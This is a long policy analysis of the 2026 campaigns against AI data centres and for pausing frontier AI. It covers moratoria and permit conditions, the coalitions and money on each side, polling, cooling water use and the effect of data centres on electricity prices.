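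This is now a common position among politicians. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, looked at the 20 nominees for governor in ten states where developers plan to add large amounts of capacity in 2028. Nine wanted a pause and eleven wanted conditions, and both parties were split roughly evenly. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, backed measures to restrain data centres and said he did not want Floridians to become "road kill" in the AI revolution. In New York, the builders' association called Hochul's pause "the wrong tool" in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), but agreed that the state needed guardrails.

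The Trump administration also sets conditions, but they are voluntary. Seven companies signed the March 2026 Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to cover their own power and grid costs (Power Magazine, *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). By the White House's count, more than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined in July (*President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, 2026). Most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said nobody had approached them (Guillén, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, 2026). Turner Lee and West want the same protections written into law.

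### How the main conditions work

A separate electricity tariff for data centres deals with the risk that other customers pay for equipment built to serve them. Regulators normally sort customers into classes, such as households and industry, and divide the utility's costs among them. If a data centre is in the general industrial class, some of the cost of serving it falls on the factories in that class, and some may reach households. Putting data centres in their own class makes those costs easier to separate. Their tariff can then require a long contract, a deposit, an early-exit fee and a minimum monthly payment.

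AEP Ohio's tariff, which ended the utility's freeze on new connections in 2025, shows how the minimum works. A new data centre above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserves 300 MW and uses only 100 MW still pays for 255 MW. Requests for power fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the tariff took effect, which suggests that many of them had been speculative. The federal government has adopted the same principle for the mid-Atlantic grid. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the pledge (2026), companies there will pay for the power and infrastructure built for them "whether they use it or not".

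Deciding who pays for a grid upgrade is simple when a new substation or line serves only one site. It is harder further into the network, where a stronger transmission line may serve a data centre, a new suburb and a wind farm, and regulators have to decide how much of the need for it each one created. Vice President JD Vance wants builders to put more power into the grid than they take out, as well as pay for wires. Even a developer that pays for all its own equipment may push up the market price of electricity, so requiring developers to pay for upgrades does not guarantee stable bills.

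Water studies cover where a site will get its water, how much it will need on the hottest days and what happens in a drought. The answers depend on the cooling design. Evaporative cooling saves electricity, while a closed loop cooled by air needs little water but more power, so a council that looks only at water may worsen the strain on the grid. A study protects people only if the permit then sets a limit, and Barkin and colleagues expect many developers to manage this condition without much trouble.

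Disclosure makes the other conditions enforceable, because a town cannot fine a company for exceeding a water limit if it never sees the meter readings. Turner Lee and West explain that estimates of the industry's effects vary so much partly because companies keep the data to themselves. In Memphis, a community organisation set up its own monitoring of data-centre pollution. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business and Google have started to drop non-disclosure agreements.

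A community benefit agreement can cover what zoning cannot, such as money for schools, local hiring or a new water main. It is a contract, so its value depends on who signs it and who can sue. An agreement with a shell company may be worthless unless the parent company guarantees it, and a promise of "support for the community" is too vague for a court to enforce. Payments with set dates and published targets are much safer.

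### Conditions without the power to refuse

Supporters of a moratorium reply that companies accept conditions only when they fear something worse. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that favours AI safeguards, warned the White House in March 2026 that if its limited rules failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". Carson was using the threat of a halt to argue for regulation.

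The record of voluntary promises supports the campaigners. One critic told PBS that the companies signing Trump's pledge were also opposing state laws that would force them to keep it. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a lobbying firm that was tracking a few dozen state data-centre bills with a real chance of passing. Most would only help governments gather information, which would do little for a resident whose well runs dry.

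Developers can accept fairly strict conditions. Barkin and colleagues are much less worried by candidates who want conditions than by those who want a pause, because a company can pay for the upgrade or change the cooling and then build. A company's willingness to build does not show that a condition has failed if the company has paid for the harm as intended, although campaigners can read it as proof that conditions are too weak.

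Both sides want rules, so they are closer than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether companies may build while governments write those rules. In June 2026 more than 520 organisations signed Food & Water Watch's letter asking Congress for a full national halt, but an earlier letter from the group had asked for one only "until adequate regulations can be enacted". A halt gives companies a reason to help finish the rules, but it also gives opponents of all data centres a reason to block them.

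A local board can set the strongest conditions when it still has the power to reject a project, as in Loudoun County. If it lacks that power, a short pause to change the zoning code is a reasonable first step, even for someone who eventually wants the data centre built.

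## Who supports and who opposes the campaigns

Opposition to data centres extends well beyond people who worry about AI. Most Republicans, most Democrats and most heavy users of AI oppose them. The pause campaign has a small core of activists who fear human extinction, and in 2026 it gained allies among unions, religious groups and progressive organisations. The two campaigns overlap mostly on the American left. Developers, the White House and some well-funded political groups oppose both campaigns.

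### Motives for a halt

Rural residents and conservatives mostly want to defend land and local control. In a March poll by Gallup (2026), 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building an AI data centre in their area, a gap of 12 points. The gap was 29 points on whether they worried "a great deal" about the environmental impact of data centres. Many Republicans therefore probably object for other reasons, such as noise, lost farmland, higher bills or a belief that the county should decide for itself.

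Environmental groups object mainly that data centres add to demand for water and electricity, and that the extra electricity demand encourages utilities to keep burning gas. In the United States, these groups include Food & Water Watch and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group best known for promoting the Green New Deal. Extinction Rebellion makes a similar case in Britain.

Economic populists care more about who profits and who loses work. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are the best-known on the left. On the right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on Interstate 35 (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He fears AI that works well,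 so cleaner data centres and safer models would not help him.

The people who fear losing control of AI are few but very committed. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a British astrophysics student who had hoped to find ways to extend human life. She now believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her studies on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. Benjamin Schmidt, an activist in Berlin, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics for the same reason, according to the Walsroder Zeitung.

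Rehman still sees great potential in AI, but other protesters reject it outright. At a San Francisco protest in early 2026, one woman who refuses to use any AI said, "It destroys journalism, it destroys art." A young tech worker was there because of government surveillance, and told a reporter, "we want to build stuff" (Futurism's *Against the Machine*). Both could support a temporary halt, but they would disagree about what should follow it.

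The broadest coalition so far formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. Its signatories include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. The declaration's opening demands concern human control. One clause, reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), through which the campaign group Ekō collects public signatures for the declaration, repeats the 2025 statement's conditional ban on superintelligence. Other clauses call for off-switches and independent oversight. Groups that disagree about climate policy or taxes can all sign such a text, because keeping humans in charge doesn't require agreement on those subjects.

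### Opponents and their money

Developers and construction firms lose business when a town halts data-centre construction, and many local officials want the tax revenue. Unions are divided. The White House opposes both campaigns. People who prefer conditions to a halt, such as Turner Lee, West and many governors, can side with campaigners on some bills and with developers on others.

AI companies are less united on a pause than on data centres. Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, and Altman warned two days later that people could lose control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable quoted both men to advertise its October walkout. But their companies depend on new data centres, and a chief executive who wants national rules on frontier models has no reason to welcome hundreds of local building bans.

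Much of the industry's political money goes to super PACs, funds that may raise unlimited sums and spend them on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, raised about $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants national rules to replace differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state races.

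In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which Brad Carson runs with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. That was about a tenth of the combined money from Leading the Future and Meta, although Public First also had other donors. These sums date from early in the election campaign, before most of the spending.

The two sides mostly fought over regulation. Even the safety side's money did not fund a campaign to halt anything, since Public First wants transparency and safeguards rather than a pause. Money may also matter less in a zoning dispute, where a few hundred angry residents can sway a town board more than an advertising campaign can.

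### The alliance behind "Freeze AI Now"

The walkout of 20 October 2026 was the clearest attempt to unite the two campaigns. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, had existed for only about two months. The group summarises its aims as "a say" (public control over how companies use AI), "a stake" (a fair share of the economic gains) and "a slowdown" (no development of systems that threaten humanity's existence). Its list of partners grew from 18 to 22 before the event.

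The table groups 19 of them by main cause. The other three are Everyday People, Generation Common Good and the Center for Organizing. The last column is an inference from the groups' earlier campaigns.

| Main cause | Partners | What they sought before | What might satisfy them without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Stop the AI Race, Evitable, Humans in Control | A conditional pause by AI companies (Stop the AI Race); an end to the race for superintelligence (Evitable) | Very little, unless developers could show that new models were safe |
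| Climate and environment | Food & Water Watch, Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Campus Climate Network | A national halt to data-centre construction (Food & Water Watch); an end to fossil fuels | Fewer data centres, and clean power for the rest |
| Workers and consumers | National Nurses United, Public Citizen | Limits on AI in patient care; stronger regulation of companies | Enforceable rules on workplaces, bills and products |
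| Communities and immigrants | Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change, 18 Million Rising, Schools Drop ICE | Immigrants' rights, housing and racial justice | Limits on surveillance, and protection from higher bills |
| Women's rights | Women's March, UltraViolet | Abortion rights and action against online abuse | Rules on deepfakes and harassment |
| Young voters | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future | Higher youth turnout and progressive policies | Protection for entry-level jobs |

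Most of these groups had never made a pause in frontier AI their main demand, but they all endorsed one for the walkout. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the demand as a national freeze with greater public oversight, while KQED reported that activists wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits on the technology. The slogan does not specify which systems would stop or what would end the freeze.

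Food & Water Watch mainly wants to stop data-centre construction, but it endorsed a freeze on new models, which would not do that. The freeze is much closer to what Stop the AI Race wants, but in March that group had instead marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives to promise to pause if the others did. Its organiser, Michael Trazzi, said the pause could be enforced "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

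Irreplaceable has much less faith in company promises. In its call to join the walkout, it says the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". Mills reports that Pull The Plug UK, a co-organiser of London's December march, argues that policy cannot rest on frameworks designed by the companies it is supposed to govern. Trazzi's approach could work faster if the companies cooperated, but the antitrust risk makes a joint promise difficult, and a promise not backed by law would be hard to enforce.

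The alliance is also politically narrower than the group that signed the declaration. It includes no prominent conservative organisation, and several partners exist mainly to help Democrats or progressive causes, so rural Republicans who oppose a nearby data centre would recognise few of the names. PauseAI signed the declaration but is not listed as a walkout partner.

The partners also differ on timing. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable proposes to recruit supporters in 2026, agree a shared federal agenda in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. That is reasonably quick for a major federal law, but it would be too late for Rehman and for the researchers who think AI could start to improve itself within two years. They need a freeze now, while most of the other partners can wait for a good law.

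### Turnout

Besides the two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, dozens of students from different majors walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If those two were typical of the 50 walkouts, with about 25 to 50 people each, roughly 1,250 to 2,500 people took part nationally. The total could be considerably higher if there were a few large rallies, or lower if some planned walkouts attracted almost nobody.

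Students were central to the event. An updated list from Irreplaceable showed 22 planned sites, 19 of them colleges or universities. One was the University of Central Oklahoma in Edmond, a city that already has a data-centre moratorium.

San Francisco protests did not obviously grow during the year. Campbell reported dozens of people at the March protest. In September, a few days after the warnings from Amodei and Altman, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The October rally was about the same size.

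London has attracted larger crowds. Hundreds gathered early in the year in King's Cross, a technology district. PauseAI's November rally, which it called its largest yet, drew between several hundred and 1,000 people. In December, hundreds marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, with some placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

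These numbers are small for a danger that the organisers think could kill everyone. Planning disputes are easier to organise around because residents know the site and the date of the vote and can press council members who live nearby. People who worry about superintelligence have no such local meeting to attend. Schmidt found it strange that so few others seemed interested in where AI was heading, even after ChatGPT made the technology familiar.

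### Polls on a data centre nearby

Far more people support the campaigns in polls than join protests, but poll results depend heavily on the question. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 adults by telephone from 2 to 18 March 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. It asked whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", and offered no middle option. Seventy-one per cent were opposed, and 48% were strongly opposed. In the same survey, only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

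At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found just 49% opposed. Its respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed new data centres in their area, and many had no firm view. Most also answered online, which may account for some of the difference. The centre's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had risen to 61% when the question was repeated in the summer with 1,320 adult citizens.

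A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found more support than opposition for data centres, until the question mentioned higher bills. A Decision Desk poll in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) is at the other extreme.

| Poll | What it asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
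| Gallup, March 2026 | An AI data centre in your area, no middle option | 27% | 71% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | New data centres in your area, "neither" allowed | 21% | 49% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | The same | 14% | 61% |
| Politico | A new data centre in your area | 37% | 28% |
| Politico | The same, if it added $5 a month to your energy bill | 23% | Not reported |
| Politico | The same, if it added $50 a month | 12% | Not reported |
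| Decision Desk, 2026 | AI data centres near your home | 4% (strong support only) | 69% |

The rise in Annenberg's figures is the best evidence of a real change, because the same organisation asked the same question twice. The Politico result shows how much electricity prices matter, since an extra $5 a month reduced support for data centres by more than a third. A developer who could credibly promise stable bills might therefore win back some people, though probably few of the 48% who told Gallup they were strongly opposed.

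### Polls on slowing or stopping AI

A steady majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the figure for 17–23 February was 63%, even though 16% answered "not sure". YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in early May. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September (margin of error 2.9 points), 64% chose "too fast" rather than "about right" or "too slow".

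Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI development. Around the start of June, about two-thirds of them told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, close to the Democrats' 71%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats gave that answer to AP-NORC in September. Trump attacked calls for a slowdown between the two polls, which could explain the wider gap, but so could differences in the pollsters' methods.

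People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. About a week earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported strong support for Sanders and Casar's bill, which would do both. The two findings are consistent if many people see a temporary pause as a way to slow development. In late October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This is little evidence of whether they would support a pause on the models people use now.

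Questions about China can also produce one-sided answers. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, but few people would choose to be careless. It would be harder for voters to say whether they still wanted a pause if Chinese laboratories kept working.

It is much less clear how many people would base their vote on the issue. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China. But respondents could call every goal important, and they did not have to choose between AI and other issues, such as health care or food prices.

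In Politico's poll, 29% of people chose higher electricity costs as their biggest worry about AI, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. This helps to explain why a dispute over a power line can draw a crowd more easily than a rally about superintelligence. Neither party is clearly more trusted on the issue. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% of people trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

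### Whether the alliance can last

Residents who oppose a particular project have a clear reason to stop campaigning once it is dropped. The Annenberg surveys suggest that most of them do not oppose AI in general. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost daily, 29% expected it to harm the country, but 60% opposed a data centre nearby.

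If a developer withdraws, or pays for the grid and cuts the noise, the campaign in that town could therefore lose many members. The national movement may still keep its size, because each new proposal brings in more residents. Hundreds of data centres are planned, so this should continue for years. But a movement that depends on new recruits from each dispute will find it harder to keep experienced organisers and agree on a long-term aim than one whose members stay.

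Organisers disagree about how to deal with this. Irreplaceable wants to turn existing anger "over data centers, electric bills, layoffs, and what AI is doing to our kids" into support for federal legislation. This brings in many more people than the approach of Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI, who think a movement needs one clear demand. But a single demand makes it harder for politicians to satisfy the movement with a law on household bills and leave frontier AI alone. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch is further from both. She questions whether the industry can operate responsibly at all, while Irreplaceable wants AI that "speeds up science" and benefits everyone.

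Working with environmentalists gives AI-safety groups experienced organisers and access to disputes in which the public can block something. It also lets them point to harms that people can see, which makes it easier to start a conversation about a danger that has not yet happened.

Safety groups that add claims about climate and water could also lose some of their appeal to Republicans. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, but that the parties disagreed much more about minimising environmental harm. If one of the environmental claims turns out to be wrong, opponents can use the mistake to cast doubt on warnings about extinction, which are much harder to check.

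Safety groups can avoid much of this drawback by supporting local moratoria without adopting every argument for them. Annenberg found that 54% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area, and the groups could appeal to them on local consent or household bills without mentioning the climate. The groups would still have to be honest that their main concern is AI models. Otherwise, residents may feel used if the activists keep protesting after the local dispute is settled.

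Legislators could deliberately divide the alliance by meeting only some of its demands. A law that capped utility bills and water use but ignored frontier models would give the environmental and consumer groups a real victory and the safety groups almost nothing. A law that froze frontier training but let construction continue would do the reverse. Irreplaceable will have to decide which of these it could accept when it tries to write a shared federal agenda in 2027.

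## Water, electricity and household bills

Data centres consume a small share of America's water, but one large site can need more on a hot day than a small town has to spare. Up to 2024, data centres probably lowered average household electricity rates in many states, but they now raise costs in the mid-Atlantic region, where power stations are scarce. A halt on construction would ease some of these problems, but a narrower rule could do as much for most of them.

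### How cooling uses water

Almost all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat, which operators remove in two stages. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that air or liquid first carries the heat away from the servers. The liquid circulates in a sealed loop and loses almost no water. Then either a cooling tower releases the heat outdoors by evaporating water, or a dry cooler does so by blowing air over coils, like a car radiator.

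Developers often promise a "closed-loop" cooling system, but the phrase may describe only the first stage of cooling. One company is building a campus in Indiana with a loop that recirculates the same water. According to Han and colleagues, it has still secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Operators like evaporative cooling because it saves electricity. Company figures suggest that water-cooled sites can use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer, though the difference over a whole year is smaller. One company runs two sites in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6–10% more electricity for the same computing. Dry cooling needs the most extra power on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

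People who publish figures on data-centre water use often confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a Pacific Institute brief, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) found that a typical large data centre consumes 74% of what it withdraws. The average for American public water supplies is about 12%, since homes send most of their water back through the sewers. A data centre therefore leaves much less water for users downstream than a housing estate that withdraws the same amount.

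The power stations that supply data centres also use water. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it to cool their steam, while wind and solar farms need very little. Studies put this indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times what data centres consume on site. Much of the disagreement is about hydropower, because reservoirs lose much water to evaporation. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, excludes hydropower and gives 0.47 gallons (1.8 litres) per kilowatt-hour for the other plants. *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, by the blogger Andy Masley, uses 4.35 litres for the average kilowatt-hour.

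Jonathan Koomey, who helped write the best-known national estimate, told WIRED (2025) that he increasingly thinks water used by power stations should not count towards data centres' water use, because people rarely count it for other industries. Power stations' water use matters for a river basin, but most of the water is untreated and never passes through a town's pipes.

### A worked example

If the computers at a data centre draw 100 MW all day, they use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours. Cooley and Shimabuku cite an estimate of 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for AI data centres. At that rate, the data centre would use 4.3 million litres a day, or about 1.1 million US gallons.

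That assumption is high. Han and colleagues compared 12 large operators and found company-wide averages from 0.06 to 1.36 litres. A closed-loop site that evaporates water only in hot weather might average 0.1 litres, the lowest figure among the five biggest technology companies. The last column of the table uses Masley's estimate that 260 square miles of irrigated corn consume 150 million gallons a day.

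| Cooling | Litres per kilowatt-hour | Litres a day | US gallons a day | Irrigated corn that uses as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, estimate for AI sites | 1.8 | 4.3 million | 1.1 million | 2 square miles |
| Average US data centre, 2023 | 0.36 | 860,000 | 230,000 | 0.4 square miles |
| Closed loop, with evaporation in hot weather | 0.1 | 240,000 | 63,000 | 0.1 square miles |
| Closed loop, with dry coolers only | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

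Generating the electricity consumes a further 4.3 million litres of water a day at ITIF's rate, or 10.4 million at Masley's. Dry coolers need more power, and if they add 6–10% to the site's electricity use, power stations consume an extra 0.3 to 1.1 million litres a day. The dry design still uses less water overall than full evaporative cooling.

Norwalk, Iowa, has about 15,000 residents and in March 2026 had 650,000 gallons a day in reserve for new industrial users. The evaporative site would need almost twice that on an average day, while the closed-loop site would need about a tenth of it. But a waterworks must also meet peak demand, which can be far above the average. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that uses 23,000 gallons on an average day but requested 700,000 for its peak. A site like that would use all of Norwalk's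 reserve on the hottest day of the year.

Even the evaporative site uses a modest amount of water compared with farming. In a dry county where a farmer and a data centre can draw on the same source, the farmer could free enough water for the site by no longer irrigating two square miles of corn. That would not help much around Norwalk, because most Iowa corn grows on rain alone and the area is short of treated water and pipes.

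### The national totals

Most national figures come from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to ITIF's summary, data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion. Together that is less than 1% of American water consumption. On-site consumption had roughly tripled since 2014.

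Later work mostly agrees with Berkeley Lab about cooling. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports two Harvard researchers' estimate that 472 large American sites account for about 300 billion litres of water a year. Roughly three-quarters of this is for electricity, which leaves about 75 billion litres for cooling, close to Berkeley Lab's 66 billion. The researchers' figure for power stations is less than a third of Berkeley Lab's.

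The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts data centres' direct use at about 2% of total American water consumption, which looks wrong. It also gives a total of 17 billion gallons for 2023, which is only about 0.04% of the national total by Masley's figure of 132 billion gallons a day. The 2% figure is much nearer to data centres' share of what public water systems consume, which would be about 1% by Han and colleagues' figures.

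Data centres' use of electricity and water will probably rise quickly. In Berkeley Lab's updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues project that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. Han and colleagues project that if operators keep using water at the 2024 rate, data centres will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year on site by 2030, or 4–7% of what public water systems consume. Steady improvements in cooling could halve that.

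### Small totals and local shortages

Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and says he is no expert on water, argues that people are alarmed about AI's water use because they don't compare it with other uses. He estimates that data centres consumed 0.2% of America's fresh water in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity, and that AI accounted for about a fifth of that. Berkeley Lab's higher figure for power stations would raise the data-centre share to about 0.5%, which is still small.

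Masley makes the same argument about dry places. Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, is in a desert and has attracted many data centres. He cites an estimate that all of Arizona's data centres would use 905 million gallons of water in 2025, while golf courses in Maricopa County alone use 29 billion gallons a year. He calculates that data centres there bring in about 50 times as much tax per gallon as golf, so a county that wants to save water would lose less revenue by closing golf courses than by closing data centres.

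Masley has found only one place, Newton County in Georgia, where data centres seem to have helped raise the price of water, and he notes that other large factories contributed. The county also shows that a small share of water use can still lead to a shortage. When a developer there asked for another 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water."

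Han and colleagues focus on the hottest day of the year, because a utility must build its treatment plants and pipes to meet that day's demand. A data centre's peak water use can be from 3 to more than 30 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for typical users. The researchers estimate that if cooling does not improve, American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million. The new capacity could be worth $7 billion to $58 billion.

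Technology companies can afford this, and one has promised up to $400 million for waterworks near its Louisiana site. But they cannot always buy a new source of water. Shaolei Ren, a co-author of the study, told Danelski of the University of California, Riverside, that "money can't buy more snowpack."

Many developers are building where water is already short. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two-thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. The University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026) estimates that data centres could account for 3–9% of the state's water use by 2040, including water for power generation. That would be a serious new demand in a state with frequent droughts. In August 2026 Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031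 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a project there, according to Data Center Watch.

Cooley and Shimabuku gathered water figures for 65 data centres, most or all of them large. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as the average large office building, and 91% of the sites withdrew more than that average. Neither the industry's slogans nor its critics' describe a typical site. Industry representatives say that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. AI Now Institute says a single data centre can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. At a typical 80 gallons per person at home, that is 4 million gallons a day, slightly more than any of the 65 sites withdrew.

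Better data would settle some of these questions. Koomey found in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* that 7 of the 20 largest operators do not publish how much water they use per kilowatt-hour. Amazon's cloud business paid for the study, which ranked Amazon best. Operators rarely disclose their peak-day water use, the figure water utilities most need. Google began publishing water figures for its data centres only after the legal fight over its site in The Dalles, Oregon.

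### The error in "Empire of AI"

The most famous mistake in this dispute is in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025) challenged the figure. Hao (2025) then traced it to a Chilean government document that labelled residents' water use as litres when the numbers were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

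A quick check would have exposed the error, because the document, taken literally, implied that each resident used about 0.16 litres of water a day, less than a glass. The corrected figure is about 160 litres, which is reasonable for a city.

Hao's corrected text says that the data centre could use more water than all the residents. Google's application gave a maximum of 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion litres that residents used in 2019. Hao's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the site would draw its maximum every second of the year. Masley puts the realistic ratio at 0.22. If the busiest day used three times the average, the low end of the range for data centres, the ratio would be about 0.35, which is closer to Masley's figure than to Hao's.

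Hao defends using the maximum because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon did so in Aragon, Spain, where it sought 48% more for three existing sites. Even at Masley's ratio, Google's project would have been a very large new water user in a region that has had drought for almost 15 years. Google abandoned the project after a court ordered the company to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

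### How a data centre changes electricity prices

A large new customer raises bills when supply is tight. Grid operators have to run more expensive power stations, and the last one needed sets the wholesale price for all of them. Some regions also pay power station owners in advance to be ready for the busiest hours, and this capacity price can climb steeply when stations are scarce. New transmission lines add to the costs.

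A new customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires and power plants and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $50 million a year to the fixed costs, the charge falls to about 9.5 cents for everyone. If it adds $200 million, the charge rises to about 10.9 cents.

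The best evidence for lower bills covers the years before supply became tight. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres cut the average American household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities. Simply comparing states would mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. The study therefore uses the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which helps to predict where data centres went. It argues that this length has no separate effect on electricity prices after accounting for population and the size of the economy.

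The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Data centres' share of American electricity rose by only two or three percentage points in those years. Even if serving that extra demand had cost nothing, spreading the old costs over it would have cut rates by only 2–3%. Cheaper new power stations could explain some of the remaining effect, but probably not all of it.

Berkeley Lab also found that real electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew most, the American Public Power Association reports. That study covered all growth in demand, including from factories and electric cars, and does not show that the next data centre will lower bills. Wiser (2025), in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, told an audience in Michigan that the effect "could go either way." *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*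 (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived. The review also notes that Berkeley Lab's result did not hold in the region where PJM runs the grid.

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centres. Its capacity price jumped from about $29 per megawatt a day for the year beginning June 2024 to $270 for the next, and has been above $320 in the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Companies have not built power stations fast enough to bring the price down. According to the report, one reason is that investors hesitate because they do not know how many of the planned data centres will be built.

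PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, and for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total over four auctions. In the first half of 2026 this added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power, about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. An average household would pay about $10 a month more if its utility passed the cost on evenly and in full, though the real effect varies by state and utility.

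That estimate leaves out any effect on energy prices or transmission lines, so the full cost of data centres is probably higher. But data centres are not the only cause of PJM's high prices. Wholesale power cost $38 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier, and most of the increase was in the price of energy, which spiked in January.

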